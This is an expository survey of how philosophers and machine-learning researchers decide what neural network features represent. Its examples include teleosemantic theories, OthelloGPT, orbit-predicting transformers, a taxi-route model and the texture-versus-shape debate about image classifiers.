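Hermann and Lampinen used images in which colour and shape predicted the label equally well, and a test case can be built on the same idea. Suppose that in a network's training images every red object is a triangle, every triangle is red, and the correct answer for red triangles is "class 1". A signal inside the network drives this answer. After training, researchers show the network red squares and blue triangles, and find that the signal responds to the squares but not to the triangles.

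| Theory | What determines content | Frog's signal | Network's signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dretske (early) | information carried at the end of learning | unclear, as the response is innate | "red" or "triangle" |
| Neander | the causes that selection favoured responding to | "small dark moving thing" | "red" |
| Millikan | what the signal's user needs in order to succeed | "frog food" | "class 1" |
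| Shea | the most direct explanation of success at the task | "nutritious flying object" | "class 1", or what the designers wanted |

Dretske's early theory doesn't decide the case because, at the end of training, the probabilities of red and of a triangle given the signal are both 1. On Neander's theory, the feature means "red", since training can only build on sensitivities that the network already has. But this depends on whether the network responded only to color early in training. It may have responded slightly to shape as well, and both responses would have reduced the error.

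On Millikan's theory, the users of the signal are the later layers. Training shaped them to match the labels, so their response to the signal succeeds only if the image belongs to class 1. The theory therefore implies that the signal means "this image belongs to class 1", but it doesn't determine whether the signal is right or wrong about the new images, because nobody has labelled a red square.

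If learning determines the task, Shea's theory also leaves open whether the signal means "triangle" or "red". If the designers' intentions determine the task, the signal means "triangle" when they wanted the network to sort shapes and "red" when they wanted it to sort colours. The network and its training would be identical in both cases, so examining its weights or activations could not reveal which meaning the signal had.

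Swampman is a more extreme version of this problem for theories that rely on history. He is an imaginary exact copy of a person, created by chance when lightning strikes a swamp. He has no evolutionary or personal history, so on the standard theories his brain states have no content. The same would apply to a network whose weights came about by chance, even if it gave the same output as a trained network on every input.

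Bergman (2021) argues in *Should the teleosemanticist be afraid of semantic indeterminacy?* that cases like the frog have no single right answer. He arranges the candidate contents in a hierarchy, in which the frog tracks small dark moving things to track flies, and tracks flies to track food. "Low" contents such as "small dark moving thing" make the signal true more often, while "high" contents such as "food" make a true signal more valuable to the frog. Theorists disagree because they want content to explain different things. Bergman suggests that the signal has several contents at once.

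This indeterminacy has limits. Nobody thinks the frog's signal means "helicopter", because helicopters play no part in explaining why the signal helped frogs survive. Bergman compares this indeterminacy to the vagueness of "bald", which has borderline cases but clearly does not apply to a man with a full head of hair. For the network's signal, his approach would allow both "red" and "class 1". "Red" better predicts how the network will behave on new images, while "class 1" helps explain why training kept the signal.

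### Three claims about what is open

Discussions of networks often run together three claims:

- The training data do not favour one candidate variable over another.
- The trained network still responds in a definite way to every new input.
- Several descriptions of a signal may fit even its full pattern of responses.

Ambiguous training data can still produce a network with definite responses. With *n* yes-or-no variables there are 2ⁿ possible inputs. If training covers *k* of them, each of the other 2ⁿ − *k* inputs could have either answer, so the number of rules that fit the data is 2 to the power of 2ⁿ − *k*. For two variables that always agree in training, this gives four rules. For ten variables and half of the inputs, it gives 2⁵¹², a number with 155 digits. A trained network with fixed weights follows one of these rules, and researchers can learn more about which one by testing the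 network on inputs missing from training.

Even if we know how a feature responds to every input, more than one description of it can fit, because two descriptions sometimes pick out exactly the same inputs. In OthelloGPT, the moves so far determine the board. So a feature that is active exactly when the player to move owns the disc on D1 is also active exactly when the list of moves belongs to a certain very large set. No input could distinguish "my disc is on D1" from "the list is in this set".

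The other reason is that people can disagree about which responses are errors. If the signal in the colour-and-shape network is read as "red", none of its responses are errors, but if it is read as "triangle", its responses to red squares and blue triangles are. Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, notes that psychologists have disputes of this kind, for example over whether infants represent other people's beliefs or only track their behaviour. These disputes are often about more than what the infants respond to and how they behave.

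Ambiguous training data are neither sufficient nor necessary for this last kind of openness. In the colour-and-shape network, the data favoured neither variable, but the red squares and blue triangles showed that the signal follows colour. In the frog's real surroundings, some small dark moving things are not food, so experience separates the candidates. Yet philosophers still disagree about the frog. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one form of the problem arises whether or not the candidates coincide, because the appearance of flies and their nutritional value both help explain why the frog's detector evolved.

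Anyone who argues that ambiguous training data leave a feature's meaning open therefore also has to assume that past success helps determine meaning. On that assumption, "triangle" remains a serious candidate after the test, because the image contained a triangle every time the signal was active in training. Otherwise, the test shows that the signal tracks colour, and the ambiguity of the data explains only why the test was necessary.

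### Can a signal be wrong?

A deflationary position, on which a feature's meaning is only what it responds to and what effects it has, avoids much of this dispute. The signal in the example responds to red and makes the network answer "class 1", and on this view there is no further fact about what it represents.

The standard objection to the deflationary position is that it makes misrepresentation impossible. An earlier version of the encyclopedia's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* describes someone who glimpses crumpled paper blowing down a street and sees it as a cat. This is a mistake because the person's mental state means "cat". If the state meant whatever sets it off, it would mean "cat or crumpled paper" and could never be wrong. Many philosophers think a representation must be able to be wrong, so on their view the deflationary position eliminates representation instead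 of explaining it.

Egan defends a version of this view that allows for misrepresentation. She accepts that internal structures are real and explain behaviour, but treats their content as a convenient "gloss" that researchers add for their own purposes. For example, researchers may describe certain cells in a toad's brain as representing a moving wormlike stimulus, because this summarises what the cells respond to. A gloss specifies when the signal would be correct, so whether an error has occurred depends on which gloss the researchers chose.

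For many practical purposes, we can judge a network without settling what its internal signals mean. If the designers wanted a shape classifier, a network that puts red squares in class 1 has failed, whatever those signals mean. Their meaning matters more when we diagnose where a failure began. For example, the early neuron in OthelloGPT marks three discs as the opponent's after a move to A4. If the neuron means "these discs are the opponent's", it is sometimes wrong, and a bad prediction may come from that error. If it means "A4 was the last move, and B4 and C4 are occupied", it is always right, and the fault lies in how later layers use it.

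Shea argues that if a signal's correlations and function explain why a system succeeds or fails, as the deflationary position accepts, then refusing to call the signal a representation is only a dispute about a word. Egan disagrees, arguing that the correlations and the internal structure already give the explanation and the content adds nothing essential. For neural networks, the dispute makes little difference to which experiments are worth doing, because both sides need to know what a signal responds to and what later layers do with it.

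### Language models

Goldstein and Levinstein apply several of these theories to language models and conclude that the models have robust internal representations of the world. They treat training as a form of selection, since it keeps weights that reduce error much as evolution keeps traits that improve fitness. They consider it irrelevant that mutations, unlike training updates, are random, because both processes give a clear sense of what the system is supposed to do.

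Proponents of this view use OthelloGPT as one of their main examples. The nonlinear probes and interventions they cite are good evidence that the network represents the board, but don't establish whether it represents discs as "black" and "white" or as "mine" and "yours". In any single position, the player to move is fixed, so changing a disc from black to white is the same as changing it from "mine" to "yours" or the reverse. An intervention on one position therefore cannot distinguish the two descriptions.

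Treating training as selection also leads to a hierarchy like the frog's. A language model tracks patterns of words, which may help it track facts about the world, and tracking those facts helps it predict the next word. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that training can select for tracking the world as a means to better prediction. But applied strictly, Neander's theory would seem to make the model's states represent patterns of words, and Millikan's would make them represent the next word. Facts about the world lie between these two, and selection alone does not single them out as what the states represent.

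In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) sorts theories of content by whether they rely on information, which probes test, or on use, which interventions test. Theories based on information seem to work well for perception but less well for abstract concepts such as democracy. Theories based on use work better for those concepts but often leave the content indeterminate. Many theories therefore combine information and use.

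The colour-and-shape network shows why interventions may not be enough to settle what a signal means. Switching on the signal would produce the answer "class 1" whether it meant "red" or "triangle". Only new images in which colour and shape disagree can show which one it follows. Erasing a variable from the activations can have a similar problem. Williams and colleagues report an argument by the philosopher Jacqueline Harding that iterative null space projection, a common erasure method, can't distinguish the content a researcher has in mind from confounding content.

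Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, use the disjunction problem against the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that large models of different kinds come to represent things alike because they approach the structure of a single underlying reality. The main evidence for the hypothesis is that if one model treats two inputs as similar, other models increasingly do so too. Landau and Keren argue that such agreement can't show what any internal state represents, or distinguish correct representation from error. They also cite Gröger and colleagues, who found that chance similarities become more common as models grow, and that correcting for this removed much of the reported agreement, although some local similarities remained.

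## Does accurate prediction require the true variables?

The history of astronomy suggests that a network could predict very well without finding the latent variables of the process behind its data. In the early seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler described planetary orbits as ellipses and could predict where the planets would be. His ellipses didn't involve mass or force, which Isaac Newton's law of gravitation later supplied.

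### A network that predicts orbits

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a transformer that predicts orbits also learns Newton's mechanics. They simulated 10 million solar systems, each with one star and up to ten planets, and trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict the next position in each sequence. Its predictions for new solar systems had an *R²* above 0.9999. Its squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from repeating the planet's last position.

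Newton's law gives the force between a star and a planet as

*F = G m₁m₂ / r²*,

where *m₁* and *m₂* are their masses, *r* is the distance between them and *G* is a constant. Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned the model, which means that they trained it further on a new task, using the true forces at 1% of the points in our own solar system. It predicted the other forces poorly. They then fine-tuned it on the size of the force in thousands of simulated systems and applied symbolic regression, a search for a short formula that fits a set of numbers, to its predictions. Five samples of predictions gave five different formulas, none of them close to Newton's. One was *F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁))*, in which distance plays no part. The same search found Newton's law all five times when the predictions came from a simple method that had access to the true masses, positions and velocities.

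Symbolic regression returns a formula even when the prediction errors have no pattern, so the five formulas are good evidence that the model got the forces wrong but weak evidence that it applied five different laws.

The force on a planet can't be calculated from its path alone, because the planet's own mass cancels out of its acceleration and so barely affects the path. This may make the task seem unfair. Vafa and colleagues reduced the problem by including two true forces from every test system in the fine-tuning data, which left only the distance to vary. They also trained a model on pairs of bodies with similar masses, and the resulting formula was still wrong.

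### The inductive bias probe

The force experiments cover only one quantity, so Vafa and colleagues also designed a more general test of which generalisations a model favours. This inductive bias probe works as follows:

1. Choose a candidate for the hidden state, such as the board in Othello, so that every input has a known state.
2. Invent a task in which the right answer depends only on the state, for example by giving each state a random label of 0 or 1.
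3. Fine-tune a copy of the model on 100 examples of this task and record its answers to other inputs.
4. Repeat this for 100 invented tasks, starting from the original model each time.
5. Compare the answers to pairs of inputs across all the tasks.

If two orders of play lead to the same Othello board, a model that generalises by board should give both the same answer, whatever the labels were. It should often give different answers for different boards. Each property has its own score, from 0 for an uninformative model to 1 for a perfect one. Both scores are necessary because a model that always gave the same answer would score 1 on the first and 0 on the second.

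For the orbits, the invented tasks were linear functions of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities. The model often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for similar ones. Vafa and colleagues also tested networks on Othello and on a simpler problem, in which an agent moves left or right along a line of five positions:

| Network | Line: same state treated alike | Line: different states told apart | Othello: same state treated alike | Othello: different states told apart |
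|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, untrained | 0.27 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| Transformer, trained | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| LSTM (a recurrent network), untrained | 0.46 | 0.72 | 0.44 | 0.68 |
| LSTM, trained | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.61 |

Both trained networks chose legal Othello moves more than 99% of the time. But learning to predict moves made the transformer no better at treating identical boards alike, and worse at telling different boards apart.

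The trained transformer was worse at telling boards apart when the same moves were legal on both (a score of 0.46) than when the legal moves differed (0.63). When Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned a model to write out the board, it often got discs wrong in ways that left the set of legal moves unchanged. The researchers suggest that the models recover only enough of the board to find the legal moves.

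Another result complicates this explanation. A transformer that had learned to predict moves reached 96% accuracy on the new task of judging whether black or white had more discs, compared with 75% for one that had not. The first transformer must therefore have had information about much of the board. Random labels for whole boards may also be a poor test of a sensible encoding. A network that represents each square separately will tend to give the same answer for two boards that differ in a few squares, which lowers its score for telling boards apart even if it represents every square correctly.

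### Two replies about the orbits

The first reply concerns how the input was encoded. Vafa and colleagues divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and gave each bin its own token. Token vectors start out random, so neighbouring bins initially have no more in common than distant ones. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, fitted linear probes to the trained model's token vectors and recovered the coordinates with an *R²* of only 0.86. They argue that a network that represents positions this poorly can't calculate distances accurately, let alone forces.

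They then trained transformers on a single planet orbiting a fixed star, with coordinates as ordinary numbers. What a linear probe could read depended on how many past positions the network received:

| Past positions | *R²* for force | *R²* for the shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

Liu and colleagues call the first kind of network Newtonian and the second Keplerian. The Keplerian network predicted more accurately because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise.

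The result for two positions is less surprising than it looks. Over a short time step *Δt*, a planet's next position is approximately

*r_next ≈ 2r_now − r_previous + a(Δt)²*,

where *a* is its acceleration. The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the last bends the path towards the star. A network that sees only two positions has to compute something close to *a(Δt)²* to make a good prediction, and in this simulation acceleration and force differ only by a constant factor.

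It is also unclear why Newton's variables should count as the true ones. If the star's mass is known, a planet's position and velocity determine its ellipse, its place on the ellipse and its direction of travel, and vice versa, so the two descriptions contain the same information. Liu and colleagues speculate that only a Newtonian network could handle situations unlike its training data, but did not test this.

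The choice of description affects what is easy to learn next. Force is a simple function of position but a complicated function of the ellipse's parameters. Vafa and colleagues consider their probe insensitive to equivalent representations, because it tests only which inputs share a state. But their orbit tasks were linear in Newton's variables, so a network that encoded Kepler's variables might have failed to learn those tasks from 100 examples even if it had lost no information.

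The second reply concerns fine-tuning itself, which changes the network under study. Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, repeated the orbit experiment and compared several ways of predicting the force, using 50 test sets outside the range of the training data:

| Method | Correlation with the true force |
|---|---|
| Linear probe on the raw positions | 0.45 |
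| Linear probe on the unchanged network | 0.91 |
| Fine-tuning the last layer | 0.65 |
| Fine-tuning the whole network | 0.05 |

Every star in the fine-tuning data had the same mass. Fine-tuning on this narrow sample weakened the network's encoding of speed and distance, both of which had been readable beforehand. In a simulation of supernovae, Internò and colleagues found the opposite error, where fine-tuning makes a network seem to have already encoded something it had not. The original network predicted poorly and a linear probe found almost nothing, but fine-tuning gave a correlation of 0.71, apparently because the network learned the new task from scratch.

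These results show that the orbit model contained considerable information about force before fine-tuning. The probe was still off by about 25% on average, and its success doesn't show that the model uses forces to predict orbits. It also measures something different from the inductive bias probe, which tests how a network generalises when it learns something new.

When a network generalises badly after fine-tuning, the cause may be the fine-tuning task rather than the lack of a good map. Park (2026), in *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, trained a transformer on seven geometric tasks about 5,075 real cities. The network never received the cities' coordinates, but its activations formed a recognisable map of the world. Park then added 100 fictional cities in the Atlantic by fine-tuning on one task at a time. The network could use the new cities in other tasks if it had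 learned about them through angles, but only for distances if it had learned about them through distances.

### Two networks that draw the same skull

Two networks can produce the same output for every possible input and still have very different internal workings. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) propose the fractured entangled representation hypothesis, that conventional training tends to produce representations with two defects. A representation is fractured if separate parts of the network handle what should be a single concept, and entangled if things that should be independent affect one another.

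The main example is a small network that draws a skull. It takes a pixel's coordinates and distance from the centre, and outputs the pixel's colour. Running it on every pixel produces the complete picture, which shows the network's output for every input. Each hidden neuron's activations across the pixels also form a picture, so researchers can see how the network builds up the image.

The first version of the network came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred images. Users saw 15 pictures and chose the ones they liked, and an evolutionary algorithm produced the next generation by changing the weights of the networks that generated those pictures and occasionally adding neurons. Kumar and colleagues converted the evolved network into an ordinary layered one that computes exactly the same image. For the second version, they kept this layered architecture, replaced the weights with random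 ones and used gradient descent to train it to produce a skull that looks identical to the first.

Left-right symmetry appears in the early layers of the evolved network and persists, and different neurons correspond to features such as the eyes and mouth. In the trained network, the symmetry appears only at the output. Kumar and colleagues then varied one weight at a time. In the evolved network, one weight opened and closed the mouth and another made the skull wink. In the trained network, changing a weight distorted the picture and broke its symmetry.

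The trained network might have tidy features that lie along combinations of neurons, which pictures of single neurons would not reveal. Kumar and colleagues checked this by changing many weights at once in random directions, a test that doesn't depend on how the neurons are arranged. The evolved network's skull still varied in meaningful ways, but the trained network's did not. This result is consistent with the identifiability theorems, which constrain the representation that feeds the output but not the computation before it.

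The skull is limited evidence about large models. The network trained on a single picture, which couldn't show that a mouth can open. A language model trains on text that uses the same concept in many contexts, and Kumar and colleagues accept that enough examples might unify a fractured representation. Gradient descent may also not be the cause of the fracturing. Kumar and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which the evolutionary algorithm had to reproduce Picbreeder images as fixed targets, without human choices, and produced much more bloated networks than the originals. *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime* (2026) reports that gradient descent can find well-organised networks for such images, but only within a narrow range of depths and connection patterns.

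The direct evidence from language models is mostly behavioural. For example, GPT-3 correctly added 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers, but failed all three times with 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese. GPT-4 did not make this mistake. Kumar and colleagues point out that GPT-4 might have a single procedure for addition or just more separate procedures than GPT-3, and that we can't tell which from its correct answers. GPT-3's wrong answers are also only weak evidence of separate procedures, since a single unreliable procedure could produce them.

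A better test is whether the internal organisation affects later learning. According to *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026), well-organised networks forget less of what they learned when they are trained on something new. Its experiments use variations of Picbreeder images, such as a skull opening its mouth. But four of the five sets of variations were made by changing a single weight in the evolved network, so these tasks suited that network by design.

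### A good map and illegal turns

Wrong outputs can be as misleading about a network's internals as correct ones. In 2024, Vafa and colleagues trained transformers to continue taxi rides through Manhattan, given the start, the destination and the turns so far. The best one, trained on random routes, chose legal turns 99% of the time. But when the researchers reconstructed a street map from its rides, the map contained many impossible streets, and they concluded that the network was far from learning the real map.

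Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the same network and found an accurate map inside it. For 99.6% of intersections, they could identify the taxi's position from the activations at least 90% of the time. To test whether the network uses this information, they subtracted the activation direction for the taxi's current intersection and added the one for another intersection near the destination. For 94% of intersections, the network's next turn was correct for the new position in more than half of the trials. A separate signal encoded which way the destination lay. Without it, the network still chose legal turns but had great difficulty reaching distant destinations.

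The illegal turns occur because the network's directions for different intersections overlap. There are 4,516 of these directions, and 244 dimensions contain 90% of their variation. On ordinary rides, the signal for the taxi's true position is strong enough that the overlap doesn't matter. The signal weakens when the taxi has made many turns and is still far from its destination. Another intersection's direction can then become more active, and the network may choose a turn that is legal only there. These conditions hold for 0.1% of positions in ordinary rides and 5.4% in the test that produced the impossible map. In that test, the network made illegal turns on 8.5% of rides, which fell to 2.7% when Beckmann and colleagues strengthened the correct signal after every turn.

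The network also tends to store intersections where a taxi can make the same legal turns in similar directions, which Beckmann and colleagues call affordance packing. They sorted the intersections into 104 groups by legal turns, and for 91% of the intersections, the direction was closer to the average of its own group than to that of any other. This packing limits the damage from errors, even though similar directions are easier to confuse. If the network confuses two intersections with the same legal turns, its next turn is still legal, and it can often recover the true position from its record of earlier positions.

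Vafa and colleagues treated grouping by legal moves as a sign that a network lacks the underlying state. In the taxi network, this grouping coexists with a map that distinguishes almost every intersection. The grouping also appears early in training, when the network can predict legal turns but can't yet distinguish individual intersections.

### When prediction forces the latents

Two histories are equivalent if each possible future has the same probability after one as after the other. A perfect predictor has to distinguish histories that are not equivalent, because otherwise it would be wrong about at least one of them, but it can treat equivalent histories alike. Any internal state that distinguishes non-equivalent histories therefore satisfies the training objective, whatever its form.

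A transformer doesn't have to store all these distinctions at one position, since it can compute them later from its input, as in Othello. A recurrent network can't go back to earlier input, so it has to keep them in its state. This may be why the LSTM did better than the transformer on the line of five positions, although it didn't do better in Othello.

Prediction can force a network to track a latent variable only if the variable affects the future. A star's mass determines how fast its planets orbit, for example, but a small planet's mass has almost no effect on its own path. The training data must also include examples of the effect. Beckmann and colleagues compared the taxi network, which was trained on random routes, with one of the same size trained on slightly varied shortest routes. By the same measure of accuracy, they could identify 99.6% of intersections from the first network's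 activations and 17% from the second's. The streets were the same, but efficient routes show far fewer of the moves a taxi could make at each intersection.

Even when both conditions hold, the network can represent the latents in any form that preserves the necessary distinctions, as Kepler's and Newton's variables both do. Training on more tasks can narrow the range of forms. Park found that networks trained on a single geometric task arranged the same cities in very different ways. Networks trained on two or three tasks had much more similar representations, even when the networks had no task in common. A likely reason is that fewer representations work well for several tasks than for one.

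Experimental data may not identify a single internal mechanism. Thomas (2025) notes in *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* that different mechanisms can agree on every result of intervening on the observable variables, so even a perfect predictor could have learned any of them.

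## Texture or shape: what do tests of image classifiers measure?

An object's shape and texture nearly always indicate the same class in ordinary photographs, so a classifier's accuracy on such photographs can't show which of the two it uses. The best-known test of this led to the claim that image networks rely on texture, while people rely on shape. Researchers have since revised that claim, and they still disagree about what the tests measure.

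### The cue-conflict test

*ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) tested four convolutional networks (CNNs), which process a picture by sliding small filters across it. All four had learned from ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes. The networks did much worse than people on black silhouettes and line drawings, which have little or no texture. But the networks had never seen such pictures, so unfamiliarity could explain the failures as well as reliance on texture could.

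The researchers therefore made pictures in which the two cues disagreed. They used style transfer, an algorithm that keeps the layout of one picture but gives it the local patterns of another, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. They combined 160 pictures of objects with 48 textures to make 1,280 images in 16 categories. All four networks had classified the original objects and textures correctly. The score is

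*shape bias = n_s / (n_s + n_t)*,

where *n_s* is the number of answers that match the shape and *n_t* the number that match the texture. Any other answer is left out, as are the 80 images whose shape and texture belong to the same category.

People saw each image for 0.3 seconds and then clicked on one of 16 icons. Their instructions did not mention shape or texture.

| Observer | Shape bias |
|---|---|
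| People | 95.9% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% |

Geirhos and colleagues then repainted every ImageNet picture in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer indicated the class. A ResNet-50 trained on these pictures had a shape bias of 81%. The architecture can therefore learn to use shape, but training on ordinary ImageNet does little to encourage this. A network that received only patches of 9 × 9 pixels, without information about how they fitted together, still had the right class among its top five predictions for 70% of ordinary ImageNet pictures, compared with 10% of the repainted ones.

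### The effect of training data

In *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019) looked for the source of the preference for texture. They trained networks on images of large letters, each made up of small copies of a different letter. AlexNet and ResNet-50 learned to name the large letter at least as accurately as the small one, so CNNs have no general difficulty with shape.

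Part of the texture bias comes from random cropping, a routine step in training. A crop may cover as little as 8% of a photograph, and one that small often cuts off an animal's outline but keeps its fur, which makes texture the more available cue. Cropping from the centre instead raised ResNet-50's shape bias from 19.5% to 28.4%. Combining random crops of at least 64% of the picture with distorted colours, blur, noise and longer training raised shape bias to 62.2%, but accuracy on ImageNet fell from 76.6% to 71.1%.

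A network's shape bias can rise mainly because it names the texture less often. When the researchers applied only a filter that picks out edges, shape bias rose from 19.5% to 24.8%. Answers that matched the texture fell from 48.4% to 38.9% of all images, while answers that matched the shape rose only from 11.7% to 12.8%. With the full set of changes, shape answers rose much more, from 11.7% to 38.3%.

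### Problems with the conflict images

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, raise three objections to the test:

- The textures carry more than texture. Style transfer also copies colours and pieces of outline, so a network that answers "clock" may have recognised parts of clocks.
- The texture covers the background as well as the object. A network that adds up evidence from the whole picture therefore receives much more of it for the texture's category.
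- The icons that people clicked on showed the outlines of objects, which may have encouraged them to answer by shape.

The original materials support the first objection. For manufactured objects, Geirhos and colleagues used pictures of many copies of the object as the texture, so the "bottle" texture showed many bottles. The third objection is harder to assess. Burgert and colleagues' own study with people used written category names but no conflict images, so it can't show how much the icons mattered.

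Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, checked whether people can recognise the cues. They asked 88 people to name the shape in some images and the texture in others, and measured agreement on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. For the conflict images, agreement was 0.73 on shape but only 0.29 on texture. If people can't tell what a texture is meant to be, their preference for shape is not very informative.

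The scoring also affects the result. ImageNet networks classify images into 1,000 classes, but the test considers only a few of them. When Kim and colleagues tested a large set of CNNs with all 1,000 classes allowed, the predictions matched the shape in 4% of images and the texture in 21%. Restricting the classes raised these figures to 20% and 30%. A shape bias calculated from these averages would be 16% without the restriction and 40% with it, for the same networks and images.

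### Removing one cue at a time

Burgert and colleagues weakened one cue in ordinary photographs, instead of setting texture against shape, and measured how much accuracy was left. They used 800 ImageNet photographs from 16 categories. To suppress texture, they applied a filter that smooths surfaces but keeps strong edges. To disrupt global shape, they cut each picture into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffled the pieces. A 6 × 6 grid also broke up local shape, such as the outline of an ear or a wheel. Twenty people did the same task.

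The table gives the share of original accuracy that remained. CLIP is a network trained to match pictures with captions.

| Observer | Texture suppressed | Global shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97.9% | 96.5% | 76.3% |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 79.5% | 83.2% | 27.6% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 86.7% | 94.3% | 61.8% |
| ConvNeXtV2, a newer CNN | 92.5% | 94.9% | 64.7% |
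| EfficientNet | 89.2% | 87.0% | 24.0% |
| CLIP, with a transformer | 94.9% | 95.9% | 75.8% |

Shuffling the pieces of each image cut the standard ResNet-50's accuracy to 28% of its original level. A model that relied on texture alone should have lost little accuracy, because each piece keeps its surface pattern. Burgert and colleagues conclude that CNNs rely mainly on local shape and that better training can greatly reduce this reliance, though EfficientNet remained just as fragile.

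The experiment is good evidence against the claim that the network uses only texture, but weaker evidence about the relative importance of texture and shape. By the researchers' own measures, the smoothing filter left about half of the texture, while shuffling 36 pieces created edges that belong to no object. Suppressing texture also hurt the standard network's performance slightly more than the coarser shuffle did, so the case for shape depends on the finer shuffle.

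Some of the disagreement is about what counts as texture. Geirhos and colleagues treat a picture of a crowd of bottles as a texture because its statistics are much the same everywhere. Under Burgert and colleagues' definition, the outline of each bottle is local shape. A network that detects small pieces of outline, wherever they are, could therefore count as texture-biased under the first definition and shape-reliant under the second.

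The answer also depends on the task. When Burgert and colleagues trained ResNet-50s on satellite and aerial pictures, suppressing texture substantially reduced performance, probably because fields and housing estates differ mainly in their surface patterns. Networks for medical images depended more on colour.

### Making the losses comparable

The suppression test assumes that smoothing a picture and shuffling it are equally severe. Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, point out that a large drop in accuracy may mean only that the change destroyed a lot of information. They measured the damage without using the networks under test. Each picture became a list of fixed measurements of its patterns at several scales and positions, and the researchers calculated

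*J = (scatter between categories) / (scatter within categories)*.

A high *J* means that the categories are easy to tell apart. The damage from a change is then

*SDI = 1 − J_changed / J_original*.

For example, if *J* falls from 2.0 to 1.5, the SDI (semantic degradation index) is 0.25. Jiang and colleagues blurred pictures to suppress texture and bent them smoothly to disrupt shape. Bending avoids the artificial edges that shuffling pieces creates. At similar SDI values, all five CNNs they tested lost more accuracy from blurring than from bending. This reverses the earlier ranking and suggests that the networks rely more on texture than on shape.

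But matching the damage is probably not the only reason for the reversal. At one pair of settings that the researchers had not matched, blurring already did more harm than bending in four of the five CNNs. Blurring also weakens outlines. It reduced one measure of how well edges survive to 0.57 of its original value, whereas the smoothing filter that Burgert and colleagues used had kept it at 0.86. So some of the accuracy lost to blurring may come from lost shape. The SDI can't correct for this, because it measures how much information is lost but not what kind.

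### Preference and reliance

Jiang and colleagues also distinguish cue preference from feature reliance, which the debate had often treated as the same thing. Cue preference is which cue determines the answer when two cues disagree. Feature reliance is how much recognition of ordinary images depends on a cue.

A simple classifier shows how much they can differ. Suppose it gives a category 3 points for matching texture and 2 for matching shape, and the highest-scoring unrelated category always gets 1.

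| Picture | Texture's category | Shape's category | Best unrelated category | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 5 (same category) | 5 (same category) | 1 | correct |
| Cues in conflict | 3 | 2 | 1 | texture |
| Texture removed | – | 2 | 1 | correct |
| Shape removed | 3 | – | 1 | correct |

This classifier always follows texture in a conflict, so its shape bias is 0. Yet it doesn't rely on texture, because it is still right when the texture is removed. Now suppose the best unrelated category gets 2.5 points. The classifier still follows texture in a conflict, so its shape bias is still 0, but it is wrong every time the texture is removed. A shape bias of 0 is therefore compatible with both no reliance on texture and complete reliance on it.

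The two kinds of test do give different results for ResNet-50. When an image's shape and texture conflicted, 78% of the network's answers that matched either one matched the texture. But with standard training, it kept 80% of its accuracy when Burgert and colleagues suppressed texture in ordinary photographs. These results can both be right. The first better predicts how the network will classify a zebra-striped sofa, and the second better predicts how well it will classify an animal in fog.

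Texture can also mislead a network in unedited photographs. In *Err on the Side of Texture*, Hoak, Sheatsley and McDaniel (2024) recorded how a ResNet-50 classified pictures of pure texture, then sorted ImageNet photographs by the texture each seemed to contain. Accuracy differed by up to 66% between photographs with the usual texture for their class and those with a different one. Over 90% of the images in a collection of natural photographs that networks confidently misclassify had an unusual texture for their class.

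These figures probably overstate the effect of texture, because the method identifies a photograph's texture from the network's output. If the network misclassifies a photograph as a honeycomb, its output resembles its response to honeycomb-like textures, so the method is likely to assign one of those textures to the photograph. Errors and unusual textures would then be correlated even if something other than texture caused the errors. When people chose from four textures, they agreed with the method 61% of the time, which is well above the 25% expected by chance but low enough that this problem could be large.

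### Higher scores without better use of shape

Because shape bias is a ratio, it can't show how well a network uses either cue. As Kim and colleagues note, a network that correctly names 8% of shapes and 2% of textures gets the same score as one that names 80% and 20%. They built a test of 6,000 images from 20 categories to measure the two abilities separately. Half the images are recognisable mainly by shape, such as hourglasses, and half mainly by texture, such as strawberries. Each image contains only one cue. A network's sensitivity to a cue is the average of 1/*r*, where *r* is the rank of the correct answer among all the network's possible answers. A correct answer ranked first scores 1, second 0.5 and hundredth 0.01.

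On this test, texture accounted for 0.49 of ResNet-50's combined sensitivity, compared with a texture preference of 0.77 on the conflict images. The 0.49 figure depends on the choice of categories, because the shapes and textures come from different objects. It also measures what a network can recognise from one cue alone, not which cue it prefers when the two conflict or how much it relies on each in ordinary images.

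The separate scores are more useful for comparing networks, because shape preference can rise without any increase in sensitivity to shape. Adversarial training, which teaches a network to resist tiny changes designed to fool it, raised shape preference on the conflict images but did not increase sensitivity to either cue on the new test. Storing a network's weights less precisely also raised shape preference on the conflict images, even though the network got worse at recognising both shapes and textures.

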